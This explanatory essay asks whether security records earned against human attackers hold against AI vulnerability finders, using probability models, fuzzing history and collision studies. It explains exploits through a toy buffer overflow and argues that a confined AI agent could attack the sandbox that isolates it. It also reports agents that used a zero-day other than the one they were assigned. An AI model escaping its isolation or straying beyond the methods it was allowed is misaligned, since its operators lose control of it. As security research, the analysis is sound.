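# AI vulnerability discovery and the value of security records set against human attackers

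## Vulnerabilities, exploits and security records

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a program's security rules forbid. Large programs nearly always contain some, and testing alone cannot show that none are left. People deciding whether to rely on a program therefore look at its security record, meaning the attacks, reviews and tests it has undergone and what they found. A web server that has been on the open internet for twenty years, and in which researchers have recently found few vulnerabilities, looks safer than one released last month.

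In 2026, AI systems found serious flaws in programs with some of the longest security records. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that a language model from the AI company Anthropic had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. In November, an AI platform called Xint was the first to identify a flaw that had been in the widely used web server NGINX since 2015, according to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*. These findings raise the question of whether software that has withstood human attackers will also withstand AI ones. This matters especially for software that confines AI systems, because the attacker may be the system it confines.

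### From a bug to an exploit

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave in a way its makers didn't intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, which differ on how much worse than a bug a vulnerability has to be. One covers any software mistake that causes unintended behaviour, which would include nearly every bug. A narrower definition, the one that matters for attacks, covers only flaws that somebody could use to violate the system's security policy, meaning its rules about who may do what.

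An invented example shows the difference. A company runs a small message server. Each message starts with a number that gives the length of the text that follows, and the server copies that many bytes into a 64-byte space in memory. The byte directly after that space marks the sender as an ordinary user (0) or an administrator (1). The server should reject any length above 64 before copying, but the programmer left out that check.

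Nothing goes wrong in ordinary use because people write short messages. But a user who sends 65 bytes, the last with the value 1, overwrites the marker and becomes an administrator. The missing line is the bug, and adding it repairs the server. The bug is also a vulnerability because it lets anyone who can send a message gain administrator rights. The 65-byte message is an exploit, a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain forbidden access or control.

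Real software has had the same sort of hole. Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, was a missing length check in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* explains that the code never compared a length in an incoming message with an upper limit, so a copying instruction ran past the end of the memory that held the message and exposed whatever lay beyond. Heartbleed let an attacker read too much, whereas the attacker in the invented server writes too much. The pattern is common enough to have its own entry, MITRE's *CWE-130*, in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

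Both are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch at that moment. Operating systems, browsers and other basic software are mostly written in C and C++, which make the programmer responsible for staying within bounds. Carlini and colleagues describe logic errors as a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. For example, the message server might check that a user has logged in before deleting a message, but not that the message belongs to that user. The program runs smoothly and makes no memory errors, but anyone with an account can delete everyone's mail. Logic errors are harder to search for automatically because the program never does anything that a mechanical check would recognise as forbidden.

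The difference seems to hold for at least some AI systems too. Forescout, a security company, built a search tool around Anthropic's Claude models and ran it on ten pieces of networking software. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* (2026) reports that the tool did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic. It had more trouble with logic or design flaws, such as predictable values that were meant to be random.

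People often cannot tell whether a bug is a vulnerability. OpenBSD's developers say on their security page that they fix bugs without first checking whether anyone could exploit them, and that they discovered months later that some "simple and obvious careless programming errors" they had fixed were exploitable. Not all vulnerabilities come from coding mistakes. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, notes that they can arise at any stage from a system's design to its deployment.

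A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds or uses it. Attackers prize zero-days because nobody can have repaired them yet. Attackers may already know about a flaw when a researcher finds it. In late 2026, Arni Hardarson, a security researcher in Melbourne, received credit for reporting a flaw in a 27-year-old software library that Google's Chrome browser used. Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* reports that he learned only later that attackers were already exploiting it.

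A program's exposure also depends on its attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could reach it. The invented server has one, the connection on which it receives messages. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has many. Its more than 40 million lines of code handle requests from every program on the machine, as well as network traffic, file systems and hardware devices. Some of that code is more open to attack than the rest. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), when OpenAI set AI agents to search the kernel in October 2026, a first group of agents picked out the code that matters for security and that users with few rights can reach, which was about 7% of the total.

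### What makes up a security record

"Battle-tested" and "hardened" are loose terms of praise that people often use interchangeably. Battle-tested software has withstood many attacks. Hardened software has had its defences deliberately strengthened, for instance by switching off every service that most users do not need, which shrinks the attack surface. A program can be one without the other. OpenBSD has a claim to both, and its history is a good example of how software earns such a reputation.

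In the summer of 1996, a team of six to twelve OpenBSD developers began a file-by-file audit of every critical component. They fixed thousands of security problems in the first year or so. After that, they found fewer and more obscure problems because of "diminishing returns", according to the project's security page. According to the same page, the auditors also discovered entire new classes of security problem, and often had to recheck code they had already audited for them.

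For years OpenBSD's home page summed up the outcome in a slogan about "only two remote holes in the default install". A critical website, isopenbsdsecu.re, objects that the count covers only holes through which a stranger on the network could run code. It leaves out flaws that merely crash the machine, flaws open to someone who already has an account, flaws in software outside the default installation, and whatever nobody ever disclosed. (The 27-year-old flaw lets a stranger crash the machine, so on this reading it would leave the count at two.) A security record is therefore more than a tally of holes. It also includes what people did to look for them:

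- Years in use. The longer a program has run in places worth attacking, the more chances attackers have had. Ordinary use counts for less, as the message server shows: a decade of short messages would never have set off its bug.
- Code review. Maintainers, outside auditors or volunteers read the source code. They seldom read all of it. Infosecurity Magazine describes the typical audit as covering a fraction of the code, which the auditors choose by intuition and by where the risk looks highest.
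- Bug bounties. The maker of the software pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities, so that people with no other reason to help have one.
- Fuzzing. A fuzzer is a tool that runs a program on masses of generated inputs and watches for failures. In an account from Anthropic that Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster*, reproduced, this way of working stands in contrast to that of a language model, which reads the code and reasons about it much as a human researcher would.
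- Penetration tests. Hired specialists attack a running system as a criminal might, and report how far they got.
- Certificates. An auditor or laboratory attests that a product or a company meets a written standard, such as the rules for handling payment cards.

Few programs have all six in equal measure, and a long record can be thin in places. EDK II is an open-source project from which most hardware makers build their firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. In 2026 Google and Anthropic, working separately and each with its own AI models, found a critical flaw in its code for starting a machine over a network, a faulty calculation dating from April 2008. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that by then maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it,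 and fuzzing projects had targeted it. However, the package that holds this code had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), and researchers had already disclosed nine other flaws in it in January 2024. This mixed record makes it debatable whether the code counts as battle-tested.

### AI agents and the software that confines them

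A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes, such as running a command, opening a file or calling another program. The software returns the result to the model, and the process repeats until the task is done or somebody stops it. Carlini and colleagues used a simple agent of this kind to search for vulnerabilities. They gave it a program with its source code and, in a paragraph of instructions, essentially told it to find a vulnerability. The agent then read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and started over if the guess was wrong.

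An agent's model chooses commands as it goes, so no human has checked them in advance. The agent may delete the wrong files by mistake, follow hostile instructions planted in a document it reads, or pursue its task in a way its operators never meant to allow. OpenAI met a mild case of the last problem during its search of the Linux kernel. In an early run, its agents reported 200 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine, and human reviewers found that 20 of these used a different zero-day from the one the agent was supposed to use, according to Help Net Security. Operators therefore run agents inside an isolation layer, software that confines a program, such as a container, a sandbox or a virtual machine monitor. The agents that OpenAI used to reproduce suspected bugs worked in isolated virtual machines, and Anthropic's search agent worked in a container cut off from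 the internet and other systems.

Isolation layers are older than AI agents. Browsers use them to contain malicious web pages, and cloud companies use them to separate customers who share hardware. Isolation layers are themselves software, with bugs and an attack surface, and people judge them by their security records, as they do other software.

### The argument in numbered premises

The AI finds have led many people to conclude that old security records are worth much less than they seemed. Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, a blog post, gives a popular version. It starts from a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems. The blogger adds that many of the companies with access to Anthropic's Mythos model had passed audits, paid bug bounties and kept internal attack teams, and that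 the model could still find 10,000 to 30,000 further vulnerabilities (a loose impression, and not a count). Spelled out, and extended to agents, the argument runs like this:

1. People trust long-tested software mainly because capable attackers and reviewers have tried to break it and have lately, for the most part, failed.
2. Those attackers and reviewers were people, with the tools that people had built.
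3. AI systems find serious vulnerabilities in this software that the people and their tools missed.
4. When a new kind of searcher finds what earlier searchers missed, the failure of the earlier ones is poor evidence of how the software will stand up to the new kind.
5. An AI agent inside an isolation layer could be an attacker of the new kind, and isolation layers owe their reputation to the same people and tools as other software.
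6. So the confidence that software has earned against human attackers does not carry over to AI attackers, a confined agent included.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. Who did the searching is a historical question, slightly complicated because fuzzers generate their own inputs and AI systems have also done some of the searching since about 2024. Experiments and the public lists of repaired flaws can show what AI systems find that others missed. "Missed" can mean either that skilled people studied the code and did not see the flaw, or that nobody studied it carefully. Carlini and colleagues raise the second case when they remark that models can go through even the files a person would skip, thinking "obviously someone would have checked that before".

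Premise 1 is partly a claim about what people rely on, which one could find out by asking them, and partly a claim about when their trust is justified. Premise 5 is also empirical, and it depends on whether a confined agent would ever attack its isolation layer, whether it would have the skill and time, and how people tested that layer.

Premise 4 is an inference, and a count of new flaws cannot settle it alone. Suppose that ten people had read the message server's code over the years and removed forty flaws, and that an AI system then found the missing length check. If the AI system would also have found most of the forty, the readers' work still protects the server against it, but if it looks for quite different flaws, their work hardly protects the server at all. The step from the premises to the conclusion therefore depends on how much the flaws that humans find overlap with those that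 AI systems find.

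## What a clean record is evidence of

A simple model puts the overlap between human and AI finds in numbers.

### Two searchers and one program

Each flaw $i$ in a program has a detection rate $a_i$ for the old searchers, roughly the chance that they find it in one unit of effort, and a detection rate $b_i$ for a new searcher. A unit might be a year of work by a team of experts or a fixed sum of money. The model's assumptions are that searchers find flaws at random, that their detection rates stay constant, and that someone repairs each flaw once it is found.

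The chance that flaw $i$ survives an effort $T$ by the old searchers is then $e^{-a_i T}$. A flaw with a rate of 1 has a 37% chance of surviving one unit of effort and a 5% chance of surviving three. A flaw with a rate of 0.01 has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. If the flaw is still there, a new searcher who spends effort $t$ finds it with probability $1 - e^{-b_i t}$. Multiplying the two chances and adding up over all the flaws gives the number of finds to expect from the new searcher:

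$$\sum_i e^{-a_i T}\,(1 - e^{-b_i t})$$

People can learn something about $a_i$ and $T$ from a security record. They cannot learn $b_i$ from it, however long it is.

Suppose a program has 100 shallow flaws, which the old searchers and the new one both find easily ($a = b = 1$), and 20 subtle flaws, which the old searchers hardly ever find ($a = 0.01$) and the new one finds fairly often ($b = 0.5$). The old searchers work for ten units, and then either they or the new searcher works for one more.

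| Unit of effort | Searcher | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | 63.4 |
| 2 | old | 23.5 |
| 5 | old | 1.3 |
| 10 | old | 0.19 |
| 11 | old | 0.18 |
| 11 | new | 7.1 |

By the end of the tenth unit, the old searchers have removed about 102 of the 120 flaws and now rarely find more, so the program looks mature. Their record correctly indicates that another team of the same kind would need five or six units to find one more flaw, but it is evidence only about that kind of searcher. The new searcher finds seven in a single unit, about 39 times as many as the record would lead one to expect.

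The new searcher doesn't have to be better at everything for this to happen. In the example, it finds shallow flaws no faster than people do, and it finds subtle flaws at only half the rate at which people find shallow ones. The earlier human work did help. The new searcher would have found about 71 flaws in its first unit of effort on the untouched program, and ten units of human effort cut that number tenfold. But the same work cut the human searchers' own yield about 350-fold, so someone who judges the program by that drop will trust it far too much.

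### What failure-free running can prove

Engineers who approve software for aircraft or nuclear plants also have to draw conclusions from a clean history, though they worry about accidents more than attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no other knowledge of a program should conclude from watching it run for a time $t_0$ without a failure. They assumed that failures come at a constant but unknown rate, and derived the chance that the program will run for a further time $t$:

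$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and a one-in-ten chance of another nine thousand. The requirement engineers quote most often for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Getting even odds of a billion clean hours from testing alone would first take a billion clean hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Any further confidence has to come from other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini thought the usual kinds, such as a good development process, added only modest confidence.

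The formula also works only if the future resembles the past. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another. An attacker with new methods changes the environment. So twenty clean years under attack by people may give even odds of another twenty under attack by the same sort of people, but that record can't be used to calculate the odds against a different sort of attacker.

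The chance that a single flaw survives testing falls exponentially as testing continues, but the failure rate of a large program falls only in inverse proportion to the amount of testing, so ten times the testing leaves a tenth of the failures. Researchers first measured this slower decline in IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s. Brady, Anderson and Ball showed how both patterns can hold at once in a 1999 technical report, *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*.

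Suppose that a program has flaws of every degree of difficulty, and that the number of flaws with a rate near $a$ is proportional to $1/a$, so that hard ones abound. After effort $T$, searchers find flaw $i$ at the rate $a_i$ if it is still there, which has probability $e^{-a_i T}$. Adding up over the whole mixture gives

$$\int_0^\infty a \cdot \frac{k}{a}\, e^{-aT}\, da = \frac{k}{T}$$

where $k$ depends on the quality of the original code and on how much of the program the tests cover. The easy flaws go early, and the searchers then spend longer and longer on what remains. The number of flaws left falls even more slowly than the failure rate, by the same amount each time the testing doubles. Brady and colleagues call this a version of Murphy's law, because testing removes the smallest number of bugs that is consistent with the software passing its tests.

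Brady and colleagues also draw on their own experience as developers, though they give no counts. When a team tests a program until failures become rare and then passes it to another tester, the new tester often finds several important bugs quite quickly. Each tester favours certain inputs and certain parts of the program, so bugs outside that focus remain. The example involves two human testers and predates concern about AI searchers by some thirty years.

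In 2002, Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* applied the growth model to security, arguing that it holds for any one kind of bug if there are enough of them. His extreme example is a system with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one bug and can expect to find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about one in a thousand. A large number of bugs therefore favours the attacker, even when each is very hard to find.

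Fuzzing allows a more precise estimate than most kinds of testing, because a fuzzer can log every input it tries. Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist who studies fuzzing, treats the search like an ecologist's survey, in which each input is a catch and each new behaviour of the program is a new species. If 20 behaviours have turned up exactly once in a million inputs, the chance that the next input produces a new one is about 20 in a million. That gives a rough upper limit on the residual risk, the chance that the next input exposes a flaw when the fuzzer has found none so far. But the estimate holds only for inputs that the fuzzer generates in the same way as before, so it is little guide to what a different method of searching would find.

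### Records of real programs

OpenBSD is a natural place to look for such a curve because its developers have hunted for flaws persistently. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter asked whether its security was improving with age. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Rescorla had earlier looked for this kind of decline in four other operating systems, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, and did not find it in three of them.

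Ozment and Schechter tried seven growth models on the old flaws, and only Musa's logarithmic model fitted acceptably. In that model, the rate of finds falls slowly, much as $k/T$ does. By its estimate, searchers had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of 2005. Even among the reported flaws, half had taken more than two and a half years to find. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, with 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities, and concluded that the improvement had continued.

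A falling count can mean that fewer flaws are left, but it can also mean that fewer or less skilled people are looking. Ozment and Schechter could not correct for this because vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. They could observe the model's finds but not $T$. Two other studies support this concern. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software moved in proportion to the number of fixes. Shi and colleagues found that flaws in the Firefox browser had shorter lives than flaws in OpenBSD, although Firefox had nearly ten times as many for its size. One reason they suggest is that Firefox has many more developers. A flaw may therefore live long because it is hard to find or because few people are looking.

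Even a count of flaws corrected for effort would reflect only what the searchers of its time could find. The OpenBSD flaw that was 27 years old in 2026 must have entered the code in about 1999, so it was present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, while the number of old flaws being found fell.

New software can also look safer than it is. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs, comparing the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. The first wait was longer in 431 releases, compared with about 350 expected if vulnerabilities were found at a steady rate. If searchers found the easy flaws first, the first wait should usually have been shorter. The median first wait was 1.54 times as long as the second, and Clark and colleagues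 call this initial quiet period the honeymoon.

Of the first flaws found in a release, 77% came from earlier versions rather than its new code, so they had gone unreported through at least one release. Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers need time to get to know a system. After a first find, they may look for similar flaws or reuse the tools they built, or the news may draw in other attackers. The study did not separate these causes, but all of them mean that detection rates rise with experience, whereas the model above holds them constant. A first year without reported flaws is therefore weak evidence even about what the people already looking will find, and a much longer run, even a decade, could end quickly if somebody built a better tool.

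Practitioners have long disagreed about how much a program's history is worth. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, a message to a security mailing list, Christey (2006) argued that a long history of bugs does not show how secure a product is now. He preferred to ask how extensively people had audited it, who they were, and how complex the remaining flaws were. Crispin Cowan (2006) replied that past performance, though imperfect, is very often one of the best predictors available, and that security changes only when something from outside intervenes, such as a developer learning about security or a new maintainer taking over. Both of these change the software, but Cowan's rule of thumb can also fail when the software stays the same and a new kind of searcher starts looking for flaws in it.

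### How often two parties find the same flaw

Researchers have estimated how often different people find the same flaw, because the answer affects whether a government that knows of a zero-day should tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for its own use. Keeping it secret does the public less harm if other people seldom find it. Two studies in 2017 produced quite different estimates.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private stock of about 200 zero-day exploits collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. CyberScoop reported that outsiders had found 0.87% of the stock after 90 days, 5.7% after a year, and 40% after fourteen years. According to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter of the exploits lasted ten years or more and another quarter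 lasted less than 18 months, and neither the severity of a flaw nor the popularity of the program explained how long an exploit lasted.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reported a much higher rate in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, and estimated that 15% to 20% had a second, independent finder within a year.

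Much of the gap probably comes from which flaws each study examined. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that a private group had chosen to turn into exploits and keep secret. Such a group has good reason to avoid flaws that others are about to find. Herr and his co-authors used vulnerabilities reported to the makers of popular software, whose code many people search, often with similar tools. In the model, this means the private stock has a larger share of flaws with low detection rates.

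The studies also counted different events. The RAND data record an overlap only when a flaw becomes public, so they would miss a rival group that found the same flaw and kept quiet. The blogger Hanno Böck objected that nobody can work out the true rate from one group's stock, and pointed out that Ablon and Bogart themselves would have liked data from its rivals. Reports to software makers can also miss overlaps, because later searchers can't find a flaw that the maker has already repaired.

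The length of time measured also matters, as the figures from CyberScoop show. In their joint presentation *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) warned that the choice of interval can change the collision rate considerably. Stocks of exploits may also differ. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes RAND's stock as small and possibly idiosyncratic. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average life of an exploit at closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

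For years, people held working exploits in the RAND stock while the public did not know about the flaws they used, so a clean public record does not mean that nobody has found a flaw. This contradicts the model's assumption that searchers' finds lead to repairs. It also means that an attacker or an intelligence agency may already know about some flaws that look new when an AI system reports them.

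Low overlap is also poor evidence that two searchers have different abilities. If two teams of the old kind each separately put one more unit of testing into the program in the worked example, after its first ten, on average only about 2% of one team's finds would also be among the other's, even though the teams have identical skills. There are 18 flaws left, nearly all of them hard to find, so the teams would seldom find the same one. So when an AI system reports flaws that no person had reported, that doesn't show it can find flaws that people can't. A second human team might also have found unreported flaws, though fewer of them.

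### When an old record carries over

The worked example assumed that the new searcher's advantage lay exactly where the old ones were weak. That may be wrong, because language models learn largely from text and code that people wrote, and AI agents often use the same debuggers and test tools as people. Some flaws may also be hard for everyone to find, for instance because six unusual conditions have to hold at once. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in software that several teams write separately in the hope that their mistakes will differ. The separate versions fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are intrinsically harder to handle.

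For the old record to keep its value, the two sets of detection rates must be proportional, $b_i = \lambda a_i$, with the same $\lambda$ for every flaw. One unit of the new searcher's effort then equals $\lambda$ units of the old searchers' effort, and the new searcher just moves faster along the same curve. Strong correlation between the rates is not enough. In the worked example, the flaws that are easier for the old searchers to find are also easier for the new one, and with only two kinds of flaw the correlation between $a_i$ and $b_i$ is perfect, but the record was still wrong by a factor of 39.

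Even then, the old record is a good guide only if $\lambda$ is small. If the new searcher is twice as fast on every flaw, it finds about 0.36 flaws in its first unit on the matured program, and the record still holds up well. At ten times the speed it finds 1.7, and at fifty times it finds 7.1, as many as in the original example. Anderson showed that a common factor cancels out if it applies to all the searching, past and future. If every searcher works seven times more slowly, they will have removed fewer bugs, but they also find the remaining ones more slowly. The factor does not cancel when only the attackers speed up, and ten units of human testing then count as only $10/\lambda$ units of the attackers' own.

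Still, proportional rates would help maintainers, who could measure $\lambda$ once, on any program, and then estimate what an AI attacker would find in others by extending each program's curve of human finds. If the rates are not proportional, maintainers can't make that estimate from a program's history.

An AI find can also be less damaging to old records than it looks if hardly anyone had searched that part of the program. The flaw may then have survived because $T$ was small there, rather than because $a_i$ was small. Anderson points out that assurance depends on the scrutiny a component actually gets, not the scrutiny it could get in theory. The unmaintained package in EDK II may have had too little. If nobody had looked hard at its faulty calculation, a competent person might have found the flaw just as well as an AI system, and the find is little evidence about the records of code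 that people did study.

An experiment could separate these cases. Researchers would give a human team and an AI system the same budget and have both search newly written code and long-tested code in short, separate runs. They would record the effort spent on every run, including those that found nothing. If the rates are proportional, the AI system's yield will exceed the human team's by about the same factor in both kinds of code. In the worked example, with runs of one unit each, the factor is 1.1 on the untouched program and about 39 on the matured one. If the factor rises with the amount of testing the code has had, that would be strong evidence that old records do not carry over.

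Researchers could also run an AI system on old versions of programs and measure how many of the flaws that people later removed it finds, and how many of the flaws it finds were later removed by people. They would have to make sure that the system had not already learned about those flaws from published reports. If the system finds most of the flaws that people removed, past human work has been removing the right flaws, but the system could still find any number of others. The second measurement matters as much as the first. In the worked example, if the old and new searchers each put in an eleventh unit side by side, the new one finds about 40% of what the old ones find, and the old ones find about 1% of what the new one finds. Two equally able human teams would each find about 2% of what the other finds, so a researcher who looked only at the 1% could easily mistake the searchers for equals.

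Both experiments need figures for effort, because without them, comparing a list of AI finds with a list of human finds cannot show whether the discovery rates are proportional. Ozment and Schechter complained in 2006 that public vulnerability reports lacked these figures.

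## How coverage-guided fuzzing changed the standing of reviewed software

Software security has already gone through a change in what searches for flaws, much like the one in the worked example. From about 2013, programmers had a new kind of fuzzer that could reach code deep inside a program without understanding the program. They soon used it to find flaws in libraries that people had reviewed and relied on for decades. Attackers and defenders both had the tool, so what happened next is the nearest precedent for the effect of AI searchers on old security records.

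### Random characters against Unix

Fuzzing began in the late 1980s, when a researcher was working from home over a telephone line during a storm. The rain added stray characters to what he typed, and these crashed standard Unix programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) noted that people expect such programs to work because frequent use implies that they are well tested. To check this, they fed streams of up to 100,000 random characters to 88 utility programs on several versions of Unix, and counted a program as failing if it crashed or hung.

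Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs failed, depending on the version of Unix. IBM's AIX, which had gone through commercial product testing, narrowly had the lowest rate, with 12 of 49 programs failing. The programs that failed included vi and emacs, the two most popular text editors. One of the most common causes was a missing length check like the one in the invented message server. One bug came from the same programming habit as a hole that the 1988 Internet worm had used to spread. Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018) calls the early fuzzing studies prescient about the vulnerabilities of the following decade.

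Later repeats gave mixed results. In *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), the free GNU utilities had the lowest failure rate, 6%, but more than half of the graphical applications crashed on random input. *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* reported that 7% of 135 command-line utilities on Apple's Mac OS X crashed, while 22 of 30 graphical applications crashed or hung. These studies tested different programs, so they don't prove that earlier repairs lowered the failure rate. Still, years of random testing on one kind of program should leave fewer bugs for it to find, and the low rates for command-line tools are consistent with that.

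### How AFL searches

Random input seldom gets far into a program. Suppose the message server now accepts only messages that begin with a fixed eight-byte header. It checks the header one byte at a time, with a separate instruction for each byte, and rejects the message at the first wrong one. The length comes next, and any length above 64 still triggers the flaw. There are $256^8$ possible headers, so a fuzzer sending a thousand random messages a second would need about 585 million years, on average, to find the right one.

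The security researcher Michal Zalewski got around this problem with American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, which he formally announced in a mailing-list message, *(kind of) new tool* (Zalewski, 2014). AFL records which parts of the program each input reaches and builds on the inputs that reach something new, an approach known as coverage-guided fuzzing. Two guides to the tool, *The afl-fuzz approach* and AFL++'s *Technical Details*, describe a loop that runs roughly like this:

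1. The user supplies one or more sample inputs, called seeds, and AFL puts them in a queue.
2. AFL takes an input from the queue and shortens it if that doesn't change how the program behaves.
3. It makes many altered copies, or mutations. It flips bits, adds small numbers, inserts values that often cause trouble (such as 0 or the largest possible integer), deletes pieces, and splices two inputs together.
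4. It runs the program on each copy. When the user compiled the program, AFL added a few instructions at every branch, and these record each jump from one block of code to another and roughly how often it happens. This is the instrumentation.
5. If a copy causes a jump that no earlier input caused, or changes the rough count for one, AFL adds it to the queue. It discards copies that do nothing new and saves any that crash the program. Then it returns to step 2.

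A simplified fuzzer starts with a seed of nine zero bytes and, on each try, puts a random value into one randomly chosen byte. About one try in 2,304 gets the first header byte right. The server still rejects that message, but at the second byte instead of the first, so the fuzzer keeps it and works from there. Getting all eight header bytes right takes about 18,400 tries, and getting a length above 64 takes about a dozen more. At a thousand tries a second, the fuzzer finds the flaw in about 18 seconds.

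If there were no header, random messages would trigger the flaw after one or two tries, and coverage would give no advantage. The header makes the coverage-guided fuzzer about a quadrillion times faster than the random one. The ratio of their detection rates therefore differs enormously between the two flaws, and years of clean results under random fuzzing would have been almost no evidence of how well the server would withstand AFL.

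A fuzzer can reach a flaw without revealing it. A message that is one byte too long overwrites the administrator marker, but the server keeps running. Miller and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty with programs that overwrite unrelated data and may go wrong only later. Testers therefore often compile the program with a sanitizer, which serves as an oracle, a mechanical check of whether a suspected flaw is real. AddressSanitizer, the best-known one, puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory and stops the program as soon as it touches one. Carlini and colleagues used it to check the memory errors that their AI models reported.

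AFL can do on real programs what the toy version does on the message server. For *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing only "hello" and a program that reads JPEG images. Within about a millisecond, AFL kept an altered copy of the file with the correct first byte of a JPEG, because that copy sent the program down a slightly different path. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, it produced a valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

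The AFL++ guide also reports a comparison on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to files. From a dummy text file and with a similar number of runs, blind fuzzing reached 265 jumps and AFL reached 2,597. From a valid file, the gap was smaller, with 1,409 jumps for blind fuzzing and 2,040 for AFL, but only AFL found a crash. These are the developers' own figures for a single program.

### What fuzzers found in trusted code

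Zalewski's announcement mentioned two flaws in image-parsing code, both with 2013 catalogue numbers. He and other AFL users later found flaws in much of the software that the internet runs on, including OpenSSL, OpenSSH, SQLite, FFmpeg, NGINX and Firefox, as well as in Linux file systems and OpenBSD's much-audited kernel. The list does not show how much effort each find took, but the way AFL works makes it unlikely that the finds came only from more searching with older methods.

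Since December 2016, Google has run this kind of fuzzing continuously on its own software and, through a programme called OSS-Fuzz, on other people's open-source projects. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google was using more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and about 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects. Many of these bugs were probably not vulnerabilities. The programme has grown a great deal since, and in 2026 Carlini and colleagues drew roughly a thousand repositories from it to test AI models.

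The Linux kernel needed its own fuzzer because it answers requests from running programs, called system calls, whereas an image library reads a file. One call often depends on the result of an earlier one, so Google's syzkaller generates short sequences of calls, mutates them, and keeps the ones that reach new kernel code. It relies on largely human-written descriptions of what each call accepts. Since 2017 a Google service called syzbot has run syzkaller continuously and sent the crashes to kernel developers, so the kernel had already been fuzzed for years when AI agents searched it in 2026.

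### Why the finds slowed

As maintainers repair the flaws a fuzzer finds, the same machines find fewer new ones. To learn how much computing it would take to keep finding more, Böhme and Falk gathered over four processor-years of data from AFL and LibFuzzer, a similar tool from Google, on almost 300 open-source programs. Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of new discoveries, or fewer. If finding one more flaw in the same time takes twice as many machines, the next takes four times as many, and the one after that takes eight times as many.

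Brady and colleagues' mixture of easy and hard flaws would produce the same pattern, because each doubling of testing removes the same number of flaws.

Finding the same flaws again takes much less computing power than finding new ones. On one machine, LibFuzzer took almost six hours to make 166 fuzzing runs end in a crash. Böhme and Falk estimate that 512 machines would produce the same crashes in less than a minute. A defender who fuzzes first therefore has a large advantage over an attacker with the same fuzzer. In their hypothetical example, Google's 25,000 machines have found nothing new for a month. Google then uses 2.5 million machines for another month, finds five critical bugs and repairs them. To find another five, an attacker would need at least a hundred times as many machines again, or 250 million.

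Böhme and Falk estimated the results for thousands of machines by dividing the times from their existing runs by two, four, eight and so on, as if the machines shared every useful input instantly. Real machines would do worse, so more of them would be needed than the estimate suggests. The vulnerability counts come from a benchmark of 25 programs, each with at least one known flaw, so they show how the number of flaws a fuzzer finds grows with effort, but not how many unknown flaws remain in a heavily fuzzed program.

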